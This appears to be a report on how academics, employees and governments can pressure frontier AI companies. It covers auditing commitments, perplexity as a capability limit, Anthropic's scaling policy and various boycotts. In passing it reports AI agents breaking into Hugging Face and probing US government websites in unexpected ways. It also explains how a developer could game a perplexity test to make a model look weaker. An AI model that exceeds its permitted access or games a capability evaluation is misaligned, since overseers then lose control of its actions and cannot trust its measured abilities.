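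The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports those the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

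Outsiders will be able to tell in January whether the companies have hired auditors, because hiring is observable, but they may learn little else. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments requires them to publish their findings. The companies could therefore fully keep this promise without outsiders ever seeing what the auditors found.

Some of the other wording is looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet. A company whose committee never met could still say it had aimed to hold a meeting. The controls are meant to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", which does not specify whose expectations count, much as "meaningful human control" did not specify how much control was enough.

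METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that a better arrangement can give outsiders details they would probably not have learned from an OpenAI press release. But OpenAI could redact some information. The investigation also began only after something had gone badly wrong, so it was better evidence about that incident than about how the company normally behaves.

Regular inspections matter because a target can reverse a concession after the first one. Suppose a company has secretly resumed a restricted activity and each quarterly inspection has an independent 30% chance of discovering it. One inspection will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of four finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the company withholds the same records every time, the inspections are not independent, and four may be hardly better than one. Foreign doctors may have had this problem when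 they toured transplant centres that their hosts had chosen.

### Can perplexity serve as a capability limit?

A numerical limit would avoid arguments over words such as "unexpected". On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

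Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would prohibit companies from training a model whose perplexity fell below an agreed minimum.

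The measure is attractive for a verifiable demand because a tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it on a passage the company has never seen, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is clever. Testers would need to use the same passages for every company and allow for differences in how models divide text into tokens, but both problems are manageable.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can make it much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary prose. A company at the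 limit could keep improving its models this way while their perplexity barely changed.

A developer could game a perplexity test by adding a final step that spreads the model's probabilities more evenly. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of about 1.1. If the added step lowers that probability to 0.5, the perplexity rises to 2 and the model looks much weaker. But it still ranks the possible tokens in the same order, and the developer can remove the step after the test.

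An auditor who could examine the model itself would probably catch a trick this crude. Correcting for the abilities that perplexity doesn't measure would be harder, so Kaplan's first objection is more serious for a boycott. A company might fully comply with a perplexity limit, and have that compliance verified, while its models kept becoming more dangerous. A broader set of tests would measure more of the relevant abilities but would leave more room for argument about the results.

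### When a company withdraws its promise

Anthropic once made the kind of commitment that a boycott might demand. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more powerful models sooner than it could follow the matching safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contained an unconditional commitment to stop.

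Anthropic's main reason was competition. Kaplan told Time that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping model training, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while rivals pressed ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said it could not meet the strictest safeguards by itself, that governments had been slow to act, and that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave unclear results.

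In exchange, the new policy offers more disclosure, including regular risk reports and outside review of some of them. Outsiders can verify this more easily than the old promise to pause. Under the 2023 policy, they mostly had to trust the company's own judgement about whether its safeguards were adequate, so they could not easily tell whether it should already have paused. But publishing risk reports is a much smaller concession than committing to pause if safeguards are inadequate.

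Outsiders noticed the reversal immediately, since Anthropic announced it and anyone could compare the two versions. But they could not hold the company to the earlier one. Anthropic still says it would delay development if, roughly, it were leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The company itself would judge whether both conditions held.

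## What influence do outside academics have over AI companies?

Outside academics can embarrass AI companies but have little control over what the companies build. Companies need universities mainly for graduates and published research, and professors can't easily withhold either from a single company. When academics refused Google's money in 2021, Google did not reverse the decisions they objected to. Chinese researchers and their professional bodies had more success with NeurIPS, which narrowed a sanctions rule within days in March 2026. But a conference depends on academics far more than a company does.

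### What companies get from universities

Graduates are probably the most valuable thing companies get from academia. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 442 people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 and took jobs in companies, universities or government. Companies hired 288 of them (65%) and universities 145. In 2022, companies hired 280 of 362 (77%). Companies therefore hired about as many in 2024 as in 2022, and most of the additional graduates went to universities.

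Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in a 2023 Science paper that the share of new AI PhD graduates going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

Professors can't stop their students from joining a company. They can refuse to arrange internships, host recruiters or write references, but the students would suffer first. Students could also refuse to apply, and American companies may have become more dependent on them. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. But more than half of those who earned AI-related doctorates in the United States in 2024 were not US residents, according to Stanford HAI, and many of them need an employer's sponsorship to stay.

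Companies also use what universities publish. Stanford HAI found that academics produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This may be partly because companies keep their best work secret, though they can still read everyone else's. An academic who publishes openly helps every company, including a boycotted one, and could withhold the work from that company only by withholding it from the whole field.

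Academics can more easily withhold their work on joint papers. The count of six excludes companies' joint work with universities, but Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, so at least one of those seven must have been a collaboration with people outside industry.

Academic partners matter much less in building the models. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, companies made 87 on their own, companies and universities made five together, and a university made one. The count is incomplete because the research group Epoch AI chooses which models to include, but the imbalance is too large for a few omissions to change the conclusion.

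Finally, academics give companies credibility. They referee companies' papers and test their models, and a favourable evaluation from an independent professor is worth more to a company than one from its own staff. Academics also run the conferences where companies recruit. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes a booth at NeurIPS in 2025 where ByteDance met graduate students.

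But companies don't seem willing to give up much secrecy for this credibility. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI companies on how much they disclose about their models' training data, capabilities and risks. Lynch reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that the most capable models often come with the least information.

### What universities get in return

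AI companies give universities money, computing power and access to models. In 2026, UCLA's engineering school launched a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta, Applied Materials, Broadcom, GlobalFoundries and Synopsys, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). UCLA's computer science laboratories also work with Amazon and others.

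A sum like this is large for an engineering school, but Lynch puts corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than 4,000 times the value of the whole hub. Meta is the only one of the five partners that develops frontier models. If UCLA's researchers left the hub to protest against Meta's AI research, they would also abandon work on chips with four companies not involved in the dispute.

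Universities can't match the companies' computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that in 2021 industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has since grown about 3.3-fold each year, with Google and Amazon among the main suppliers.

Academics who study the newest models often need the developer's cooperation too. Companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 only through an interface they control, and developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. A safety researcher who broke off all dealings with such a company might have nothing left to study, and the company would have one fewer critic.

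Academic laboratories depend on their company sponsors more than the sponsors depend on them. A laboratory that loses its main sponsor may have to dismiss staff, while the sponsor can usually find another laboratory. Academics with no company ties lose nothing by refusing to work with companies, but they have little to withhold, much like the physicists who renounced Star Wars money they would never have sought.

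### Who refused Google's money?

The closest precedent for a boycott of a frontier AI company began with a dispute over a research paper. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had co-written the paper, which was about the risks of large language models. Google wanted it withdrawn or the names of Google employees removed. Gebru objected, and she left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

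About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 academics and other supporters petitioned the company to explain its decision and commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Their petition included no threat of action if Google refused. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

Academics then started to refuse Google's money and invitations:

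- FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021, shortly before Gebru's paper appeared there.
- Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell University and Scott Niekum of the University of Texas at Austin, who both work on robotics, pulled out of a Google workshop that month.
- Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google.
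- Black in AI, which Gebru had co-founded, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, said in May that they would no longer take the company's funding.

The people who refused shared a clear grievance, the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell, but made no common demand. Google's managers could not have known whether an apology, a new policy on publications or the return of both researchers would end all the refusals, so they had less reason to concede anything.

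Google changed some of its procedures but did not reinstate Gebru or Mitchell. In December 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at the company. In February 2021, after an internal review, Google announced new procedures for sensitive departures and said it would link senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals. It also promised to revise how it reviewed its researchers' papers. In May 2021 it said it would double its staff working on responsible AI to 200.

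The February changes can't have been a response to the refusals, because FAccT and the individual academics acted in March. Google's own employees had been protesting since December, which seems a more likely cause. The hiring plan came later, so the refusals may have contributed to it, but hiring more people does not settle who decides what they may publish.

Google also lost very little directly, since it kept the $60,000 that Stark refused. FAccT's decision may have hurt Google more, because a company that wants a reputation for responsible AI would like to sponsor the field's main conference. But Google could still sponsor larger conferences, and there is no sign that it had trouble finding other academics to fund.

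### How NeurIPS came to narrow its rule

Five years later, NeurIPS faced a much larger refusal. It had previously barred only organisations and people on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Its handbook of 23 March 2026 instead linked to a search tool covering many more US restrictions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the change appeared to exclude companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, as well as their collaborators.

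On 25 March, the China Computer Federation called for a conditional boycott, urging researchers to stay away from the conference unless the rule changed. Caixin Global reported that some senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference.

On 27 March a more powerful body, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), joined in. CAST, the country's main federation of scientific societies, said it would stop funding trips to the 2026 conference. Its members also could not use papers from that conference as representative achievements when applying for CAST projects (CAST, *Statement*, 2026). CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

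NeurIPS reversed the change later that day, and Baptista reports that the reversal came soon after CAST's announcement. But the organisers may have been preparing the correction before the announcement, so the timing doesn't show that CAST was decisive. They had already faced two days of pressure from the computer federation, as well as complaints from researchers elsewhere, and they had to settle the new wording with their lawyers.

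NeurIPS apologised for the alarm and said the rule was now consistent with its past practice. Its *Institutional Eligibility* still excludes Specially Designated Nationals and anyone the foundation reasonably believes is affiliated with them, because US sanctions law forbids the foundation to provide them with services such as peer review.

The organisers' claim that they linked to the wrong list by mistake is plausible, because their correction also contains an error. Even after a week of controversy, the corrected page places the sanctions office in the State Department, although it belongs to the Treasury.

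### Why the boycott of NeurIPS worked

NeurIPS could not easily have replaced its Chinese contributors. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all the papers the conference accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor. The Wire China reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing overtook Google as the leading institution in 2025.

Half of the researchers who presented at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. This figure somewhat exaggerates China's leverage because it includes people who now work abroad and don't need CAST's money or approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States has been good at keeping the top Chinese-born AI researchers who already work there.

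NeurIPS needed referees as well as papers. The Transmitter reports that submissions rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. At three reviews per paper, the 2025 conference would have needed about 64,500 reviews. The dispute began less than two months before the May submission deadline, so the organisers had little time to find replacement referees.

CAST also solved the free-riding problem that most academic boycotts face. A Chinese scientist who took part in NeurIPS would lose travel money and could not count the paper towards a CAST project. One former organiser told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because others in China might consider it "politically incorrect" and their careers might suffer. Joining the boycott was safer for these scientists than breaking it, so in the model of free-riding, c, the cost of joining, had fallen below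 zero.

This made the boycott stronger, but less voluntary than the AAUP's 2024 statement allows. Researchers who want to boycott an AI company have no comparable body to support them, and many would not want one with that much power over their careers.

The demand was also very easy to meet. NeurIPS had to undo one four-day-old rule, which it said nobody there had wanted. In the bargaining model, V, the value of what the target gives up, was close to zero. Anyone could check the new wording online. A frontier AI company that stopped automating its research would be giving up something it considers essential, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had stopped.

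A similar dispute in 2019 suggests that it also matters whether the law leaves the organisers any choice. After the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large engineering society that publishes many journals, told editors not to use Huawei employees as referees. Zhang Haixia, a Peking University professor, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society. Within a week, IEEE lifted the restriction, explaining that the US Department of Commerce had clarified that Huawei employees could review and edit papers.

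IEEE and NeurIPS had both gone further than the law required, so they could back down without breaking it. But NeurIPS did not offer to admit Specially Designated Nationals, and a boycott by referees, however large, probably could not have made it do so. Changing the law requires persuading the government. IEEE had benefited from such a change in 2004, when the Treasury dropped a requirement that journals get permission before editing papers from countries under embargo, The Transmitter reports.

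The NeurIPS boycott continued after the organisers gave way. CAST's statement included no condition for lifting its measures, and The Wire China found three weeks later that CAST had kept them in place. Some Chinese scholars were still undecided about submitting. National scientific bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

If that effort succeeds, Chinese researchers will need NeurIPS less and have less influence over it. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that joint work on AI between China and the United States peaked in 2019. As the two countries' researchers work together less, each side has less cooperation to withhold from the other.

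### Does automation make academics less important?

Automated AI research could weaken outside academics' influence for the same reason it could weaken an employee walkout. If the share of research that Anthropic's AI systems do on their own keeps rising, and other companies follow, companies could use AI to do much of the work of academic partners who leave.

The graduates companies now compete for might also lose some of their bargaining power. Lynch reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while it has grown among older developers. Developers are not AI researchers, and companies still hired 288 new AI PhD graduates in 2024. But that figure predates most of the automation, so it can't show what companies will want in 2027.

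Automation might make some academics more valuable for a while. If AI systems can write code and run experiments cheaply, a company may gain more from the few people who know which experiments are worth running. But the company can hire those people, and the professors who remain outside would have to be unusually good for their absence to slow it down.

AI can't easily replace academics' independence. A company that uses its own AI systems to design, build and test the next ones will struggle to convince others that the new systems are safe. Regulators, customers and investors may want a judgement from someone the company doesn't control. Outside academics could refuse to give that judgement, or to lend their names to the company's advisory boards and safety reports, until the company met their demand.

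These two changes could offset each other in the bargaining model. In the earlier example, the institution would lose 10 from a boycott and would give up a project worth less than 5.4. Suppose 6 of the 10 comes from lost research help and 4 from lost credibility.

| Effect of automation | Lost research help | Lost credibility | Most valuable project it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |
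| Halves the need for outside help | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Ends the need for outside help | 0 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Ends that need but doubles the value of credibility | 0 | 8 | 4.3 |

The last row is the most hopeful for academics, but it holds only if somebody with power over the company cares whether independent experts trust it. The falling transparency scores suggest that companies have so far faced few consequences for disclosing less. Academics also have competitors in this role, such as METR and the auditors companies choose themselves. A company that can get a respectable assessment from one of these may not need one from an academic.

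Automation may eventually reduce conferences' dependence on academics too. NeurIPS says it ran an experiment with AI reviewing in 2026. If AI systems learn to referee papers well, organisers will have less reason to worry the next time thousands of referees threaten to leave. They would still need people to submit papers and attend, and authors might value a prize or publication less if no human expert had judged the work.

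## Do employees have more influence than outside academics?

Employees of AI companies probably have more influence than outside academics, but most of the known effects are on contracts, lobbying and public positions. In 2018 Google's staff got the company to give up a military AI contract, and in 2026 OpenAI's staff seem to have helped change its politics. No public report appears to describe staff at a frontier AI company stopping or delaying a training run by refusing to work on it.

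### Why employees are harder to ignore

The best AI researchers are scarce. In the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. One OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. But high pay can also weaken researchers' leverage, because those who leave may give up a great deal of money.

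A company can usually replace one researcher, even an excellent one, but it would struggle to replace a hundred in the same week because their replacements would need months to learn the code and take over unfinished experiments.

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a threat to leave. They demanded that the board resign, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, also signed. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a brain drain with ending the dispute.

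This is the clearest case of employees at a frontier AI company succeeding with a conditional refusal to work, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave, so the employees risked very little. They also wanted their old boss back, which threatened neither the company's growth nor the value of their shares. A demand to abandon a profitable line of research would probably attract fewer signatures.

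Employees also know what their company is building. The academics who boycotted KAIST had to rely on press reports about the new centre, whereas an engineer there could have read the specifications. Employees are also more likely to notice if the company breaks a promise, although confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell anyone else.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017. Employees who had found out about the work began to object in early 2018. By April, more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. Hundreds of academics supported them in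 an open letter.

On 1 June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later, Pichai published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The employees got much of what they wanted, but Google completed the existing contract, and Pichai said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

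Losing a dozen people did little direct harm to Google, whose parent company employed more than 80,000. Its managers probably worried more about further resignations, how the dispute looked to recruits, and bad publicity. The academics' letter may have added to the publicity, but its signatories had no work to withhold from the project.

The contract was also small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although Google hoped it would lead to much more. V in the bargaining model was therefore low. The staff petition over Timnit Gebru's departure two years later did not get her reinstated, so a long list of signatures is not enough by itself.

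Giving up the contract changed Google's work more than the Pentagon's. Maven continued with other contractors, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most prominent of them.

### How long did Google's promise last?

Google dropped its promise about weapons on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Two senior executives explained the new principles by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Some employees objected, but Google did not restore the promise.

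A company has reason to keep a concession only while it expects to lose more than it gains by reversing it. By 2025, Google was giving up more by staying out of defence work, because military AI had become a much larger business. It would also stand out less by joining in, since Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all moved into the field in late 2024.

Google's staff had also become easier to resist. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A manager deciding whether to drop the weapons promise could reasonably have expected less trouble from staff than in 2018.

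Still, the promise lasted nearly seven years, which is fairly long for a voluntary one, and it may have kept Google out of some weapons work. But employees who win a promise need to stay organised, or the company may drop it once the people who fought for it have left or lost interest.

### More than a thousand signatures and no threat

The largest collective action by AI company staff in 2026 was the July statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171, and the number kept rising.

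The signatories said that governments, companies and society might need a way to gain time, because automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing that research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or say they would stop working if the government ignored them.

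Company leaders also signed the statement, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, and Altman also said he supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Employees risk very little by signing something their boss has signed, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would walk out.

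The signatures may still have made later action easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Researchers who privately worry about automated research may now know that hundreds of colleagues and competitors do too, which is useful to anyone considering a threshold pledge.

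The US government has moved only slightly in this direction. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agreement followed a summer of security incidents, and there is no evidence that the statement prompted it. After making the agreement, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

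### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon went further than the signatories by giving up his job. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

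According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible AI company.

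*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested. Leaving cost him money, which made his warning more believable than a signature would have been.

Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend.

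Amodei also partly agreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The blog also reports that Coxon's posts had received 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as those of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024.

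Coxon drew enormous attention and considerable agreement, but there is no sign that he changed Anthropic's research. He had set no condition for coming back, so Anthropic had no demand to meet. His managers already accepted much of what he said about the danger. They disagreed with him about whether the company should stop while its competitors continued, and his departure did not change what those competitors did.

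### How OpenAI's staff changed its politics

OpenAI's employees have achieved more, at least in politics. Their dispute was over Leading the Future, a network of political groups that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given it $25 million.

An OpenAI employee told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that at a tense meeting in May 2026 employees pressed the company's head of global affairs to clarify its relationship with the network. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the network. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that one of the network's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". If the operative was right, the post misdescribed the relationship.

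Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing, over 400 times as much. Although the employees could not hope to outspend Brockman, their donations could make his spending embarrassing for the company.

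By the end of September, Brockman had scrapped plans to donate another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees, drawing on internal Slack messages. This is the best evidence from 2026 that staff pressure changed a particular decision. Employees had objected specifically to the donations, so Brockman could satisfy them by not sending the money, without giving up any of OpenAI's research.

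The evidence that employees influenced OpenAI's position on legislation is weaker. Curi reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI replied that its policy positions depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly that technology is advancing.

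Both accounts could be partly true. In the year OpenAI changed its position, its agents broke into another company and public hostility to AI grew. People close to the AI companies told Axios that executives had adapted to both. A company may also do better by shaping a bill than by opposing it once some regulation looks inevitable. Employees might have influenced how soon OpenAI changed its position, or which bills it chose, without being the main cause of the change.

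Some people in Washington believe the researchers have influence. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Axios that they had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Outside academics are not publicly known to have had a comparable effect on an AI company's political dealings.

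### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The allegations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. One wrote on 11 September of being "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

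The public evidence does not show that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for their opinions. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company said it had investigated and found a pattern of misconduct. Many other employees had criticised OpenAI or signed public statements without losing their jobs. The company had also just had serious security failures, which gave it good reason to control who shares its information. But no independent body has published an assessment of the allegations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair.

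The dismissals could discourage other employees from helping outside critics, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Employees are useful to these critics mainly because of what they know, and a researcher who saw three colleagues leave after dealings with an outside evaluator may now hesitate to answer that evaluator's questions. OpenAI's staff can apparently still criticise the company in public, but giving outsiders evidence to support the criticism looks much riskier.

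### Has a refusal to work ever stopped a training run?

OpenAI stopped or cancelled several pieces of work in the summer and autumn of 2026, and it gave reasons other than staff refusal each time:

- **August:** OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own safety policy required a pause at that level.
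- **25 September:** It paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites.
- **28 September:** It confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, as Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, recounts.

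The August pause was also narrow. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, it covered reinforcement learning for the newest models OpenAI meant to deploy, although the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow, saying its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

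Employees probably influenced these decisions in less confrontational ways. Safety staff ran the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. OpenAI called its August pause "pacing model development", which echoes the July statement. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly called for an industry slowdown, and Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate one with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that this came after resignations and viral warnings as well as security disclosures. So staff may have made a pause more likely, but nobody has reported that a team caused one by stopping work.

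At least one refusal outside frontier training has delayed a project. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. A senior executive postponed the feature. The nine engineers had some effect because they were influential, had the right skills, and acted together before the work was done.

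A similar refusal could have happened at a frontier AI company without becoming public. Companies rarely announce their training runs in advance, and a researcher who objects to one can ask for a transfer without telling a journalist. Reporting in 2026 also focused on OpenAI, so a refusal at Google, Meta or a Chinese company would have been easier to miss.

Even so, employees posted so freely that year that a large walkout would have been hard to hide, so one probably didn't happen. Employees may also be losing their ability to stop a run, since OpenAI reported in September that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

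## How should a boycott of risky AI work be designed, and how could it backfire?

A boycott of an AI company would probably work best if researchers demanded one act that outsiders can check, and spared safety research, students and work already under way. But each exemption reduces the pressure on the company. The boycott could backfire if less cautious people take over the refused work, at the same company or a rival.

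These choices are easier to judge in a particular case. Suppose a fictional frontier AI company, Northmoor, uses AI systems to do a growing share of its own research and publishes little about it. Over the past three years, 120 senior university researchers have helped to make its models more capable. Some of them draft this pledge:

- **Target:** Northmoor's management.
- **Demand:** Northmoor must let an independent auditor examine its automated AI research and publish a report, with a follow-up six months later.
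- **Refused activities:** signatories will start no joint projects, consultancies or visiting posts that would make Northmoor's models more capable or speed up its research.
- **Exemptions:** they may still do outside evaluations, approved safety research and any work under contracts that predate the pledge.
- **Signatories:** the pledge takes effect once 80 of the 120 have signed. Only people with permanent posts may sign.
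- **Judge:** a panel of five decides whether the report meets the demand.
- **Review:** the panel reviews progress after six months. The pledge expires after twelve unless at least 80 people renew it.
- **Ending and resuming:** the boycott ends when the panel accepts the first report. It resumes if Northmoor obstructs the second.

### Why ask only for a report?

Admitting an auditor who publishes was the easiest for outsiders to verify of the demands on AI companies compared earlier. It would also be a much smaller sacrifice for Northmoor than giving up a line of research. The pledge targets the managers because they can let the auditor in. Signatories would still talk to Northmoor's staff at conferences and referee their papers.

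One objection is that the demand is too small, because the boycott would end even if the auditor found that AI systems do most of Northmoor's research with hardly any supervision. The organisers accept this because managers would have less reason to open their records if they thought bad findings would prolong the boycott. The findings could later support a stronger demand or persuade a regulator to act. But people who already believe that automated AI research should stop may find the pledge too weak to be worth signing.

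To avoid a vague assurance like the one the KAIST boycotters got, the signatories should also list what the auditor must report: how much research AI systems do without close supervision, which decisions need a person's approval, whether the systems can alter their own tests or training, and what has gone wrong in the past year. The follow-up matters because these findings can go out of date within months, as Anthropic's figures on its own automated research did.

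### Refusing a company or screening its projects

Dutch universities have tried both approaches with fossil-fuel companies. The University of Amsterdam's *Research involving fossil fuel industry* describes a policy of judging each project. Since July 2023, the university has refused new projects with these companies unless they meet three criteria:

1. The project's explicit aim is to help meet the targets of the Paris climate agreement.
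2. Nobody could do it in another way or with other partners, for example because only the company has the data.
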